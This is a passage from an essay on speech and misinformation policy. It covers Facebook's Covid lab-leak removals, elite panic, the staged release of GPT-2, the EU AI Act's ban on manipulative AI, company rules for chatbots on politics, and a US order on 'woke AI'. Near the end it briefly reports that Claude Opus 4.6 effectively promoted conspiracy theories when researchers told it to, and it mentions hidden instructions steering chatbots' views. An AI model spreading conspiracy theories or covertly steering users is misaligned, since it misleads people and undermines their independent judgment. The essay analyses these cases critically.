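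Fifteen weeks later, on 26 May, Facebook dropped its ban on that claim. Eighteen scientists had just written in the journal *Science* that investigators should take both a natural origin and a laboratory accident seriously, and President Biden ordered American intelligence agencies that same day to look harder at both. The agencies have never agreed on the virus's origin. Most judged in August 2021, with low confidence, that the virus had not been genetically engineered. Some have since leaned towards a laboratory accident, also mostly with low confidence.

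In Munich, Vance cited this affair as a case of government-backed censorship of what he called "an obvious truth". The agencies' low confidence shows that it isn't obvious. He also conflated the claim that the virus leaked from a laboratory with the claim that it was man-made, though a laboratory can leak a natural virus that its staff collected from a bat. Facebook's rule named only the man-made claim, but a moderator with seconds to spend on each post would easily confuse the two, and so would a user deciding whether it was safe to post.

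Facebook's removals don't seem to have kept the laboratory theory from the public. In March 2020, almost a year before the rule, 29% of Americans told Pew they thought the virus came from a laboratory. In July 2021 a Politico and Harvard poll, which asked a different question, found 52%. Nobody can say what the second figure would have been without the rule, and Facebook was only one of many places to hear the theory.

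David Broniatowski and colleagues (2023) found that overall engagement with anti-vaccine content on Facebook did not fall after the company removed anti-vaccine pages and groups, because the content that remained drew more engagement. This suggests the policy did little good, though engagement might have been higher without it.

The removals did harm even if the virus turns out to be natural. Facebook had declared a question settled, and scientists then reopened it. Anyone whose post had disappeared could conclude that the company would hide other true things. A label would have been easier to correct. Cameron Martel and David Rand (2024) found that warning labels reduced belief in false headlines by about a quarter and worked even on people who distrusted fact-checkers. But an honest label in February 2021 would have had to state that nobody knew where the virus came from.

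### Elite panic

Officials have long worried that the public will panic in an emergency, but sociologists who study disasters have found since the 1950s that it seldom does. People who survive fires, earthquakes and bombings mostly stay fairly calm and help each other. In *Elites and Panic* (2008), Lee Clarke and Caron Chess use the term "elite panic" for cases where people in authority fear a panic, cause one, or panic themselves.

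After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, officials and reporters repeated stories of murder and gang violence among the people stranded there, but most of the reported killings never happened. The mayor ordered police to leave search and rescue and deal with looters while people were still waiting on roofs. Some people did loot, and some of them took food and water. Nobody counted how many residents his order left stranded.

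Officials had similar worries during Covid. Donald Trump told the journalist Bob Woodward in March 2020 that he liked to play the virus down because he didn't want to create a panic. A few weeks earlier the US surgeon general had told Americans to stop buying masks, saying both that masks didn't protect the general public and that health workers needed them. In April the government advised people to cover their faces after all.

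In the officials' defence, shoppers did empty the shelves, but buying early is sensible if you expect everyone else to buy. The officials truthfully said that nurses needed the masks more, but they weakened that reason by adding a doubtful one.

Research on panic only partly supports the populist view. It shows that crowds behave better in disasters than officials expect, which counts against Le Bon, but it provides much less evidence about whether someone at home can tell a good argument about vaccines from a bad one.

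### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any opening with a page of fairly fluent text, including fake news. The company feared that people would use it to mislead others on a large scale, so at first it published only a small version. It released larger ones in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Some AI researchers accused OpenAI of stirring up fear for publicity and complained that they couldn't check its results.

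There was some evidence that readers could be fooled. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University found that 72% of one group of readers judged an article written by GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for a real one from *The New York Times*. This showed that the text looked like news, but not that anyone would come across it or change their mind if they did.

When OpenAI released the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. The fear may have been exaggerated, or the delay may have worked. A small natural experiment favours the first explanation. In August 2019 two young computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full-sized model, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. No wave of fake news followed, although few people outside the field would have known how to use the copy.

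OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 did give researchers time to work on detecting machine-written text, and it made gradual release a normal option for AI companies. It also set a precedent for caution before anyone knew how strong later models would be. GPT-2 was weak by today's standards, and today's models out-argue champion debaters, so the episode doesn't prove that every warning like OpenAI's is hype.

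### Rules for the manipulator

Most of these measures fell on people who had done nothing wrong, which makes mistakes expensive.

| Measure | Whom it restrains | Who pays if it is a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and spending rules for campaigns | Candidates and their promoters | Mostly the campaign |
| Annulling an election | Everyone who voted | Voters, including those who never saw a video |
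| Removing a claim about a virus | People who post it and people who would have read it | Anyone looking for the truth |
| Holding back a language model | Everyone who might use it | Researchers and harmless users |
| Banning manipulative AI | Companies that make or use such systems | Companies with borderline products |

The European Union's AI Act takes the last approach. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned AI systems that meet all of the following conditions:

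1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. These aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, someone makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or poverty. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover.

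In guidelines published the same month, the European Commission explained how it wants authorities to apply the ban. Ordinary persuasion is allowed if it is open and respects people's autonomy, but a chatbot may not imitate a friend's voice to commit fraud. A therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to quit smoking would escape the ban because it isn't likely to do significant harm. People who object to paternalism in principle will find this exception strange, since the smoker hasn't been offered reasons either.

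The ban probably wouldn't reach the political cases people worry about most. Suppose a company secretly told its chatbot to argue against basic income, as Velez and colleagues did with their participants' consent. The technique would be deceptive, but a lawyer would struggle to show that changing someone's mind about a benefit is a significant harm, or that a particular voter would otherwise have voted differently. The Act classifies systems meant to influence elections as high-risk, which means they require paperwork and human oversight but aren't banned. National authorities are responsible for enforcement, but many member states missed the August 2025 deadline to name them.

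Rules aimed at manipulators can also reduce what the audience sees. A separate EU law, which took effect in October 2025, requires political advertisements to carry labels showing who paid for them and limits how advertisers may target them. These rules could have helped Romania. But Meta and Google found them too burdensome and stopped carrying political advertisements in the EU. Small parties that relied on cheap online advertising lost it, as did any propagandists who would have bought space openly.

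### What chatbots may say about politics

AI companies now write their own rules about influence. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, prohibited them from steering users towards an agenda of their own. Steering included leaving out relevant facts or viewpoints and refusing to discuss controversial subjects. The models may write persuasive political material in general, but not material that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group. The experiments on AI persuasion suggest that this restricts the weaker technique, since tailoring messages made them only slightly more persuasive, while including many claims made them much more so.

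The constitution that Anthropic published for its model Claude in January 2026 goes further on users' independence. It asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives, to be wary of promoting its own views, and to encourage people to reason for themselves. One reason it gives is that a model that nudges millions of people towards its opinions could make a whole society think more alike, which resembles Dan Williams's worry about diversity. It also suggests testing for manipulation by asking whether Claude would be uncomfortable telling users how it was trying to influence them. The constitution treats users as capable of judging for themselves but admits that the chatbot could still overpower their judgment.

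A company's written rules don't guarantee that its model will follow them. Claude Opus 4.6, released after the constitution, promoted conspiracy theories very effectively when Costello and colleagues told it to. Their instructions were unusual, and everyday users may get much better treatment. But outsiders can't tell whether the companies' rules make users think more independently, because nobody has compared similar people using the same model with and without those rules.

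In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which lets US federal agencies buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order's main example was a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures when it drew them, as Google's Gemini had done in 2024. The pictures were good evidence that the product was silly, but most people who saw them laughed, and there was no evidence in them that they had changed anybody's beliefs.

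The order applies only to what companies sell to the government. It allows a model to take an ideological position if the user asked for one or can easily see the instructions behind it. That is a sensible rule for any chatbot, and the hidden change to Grok's instructions would have broken it. But the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, so the government has taken a side on a contested question while demanding neutrality. A later administration could replace that example and keep the rest of the wording, and companies that want federal contracts would have to adjust their models again.
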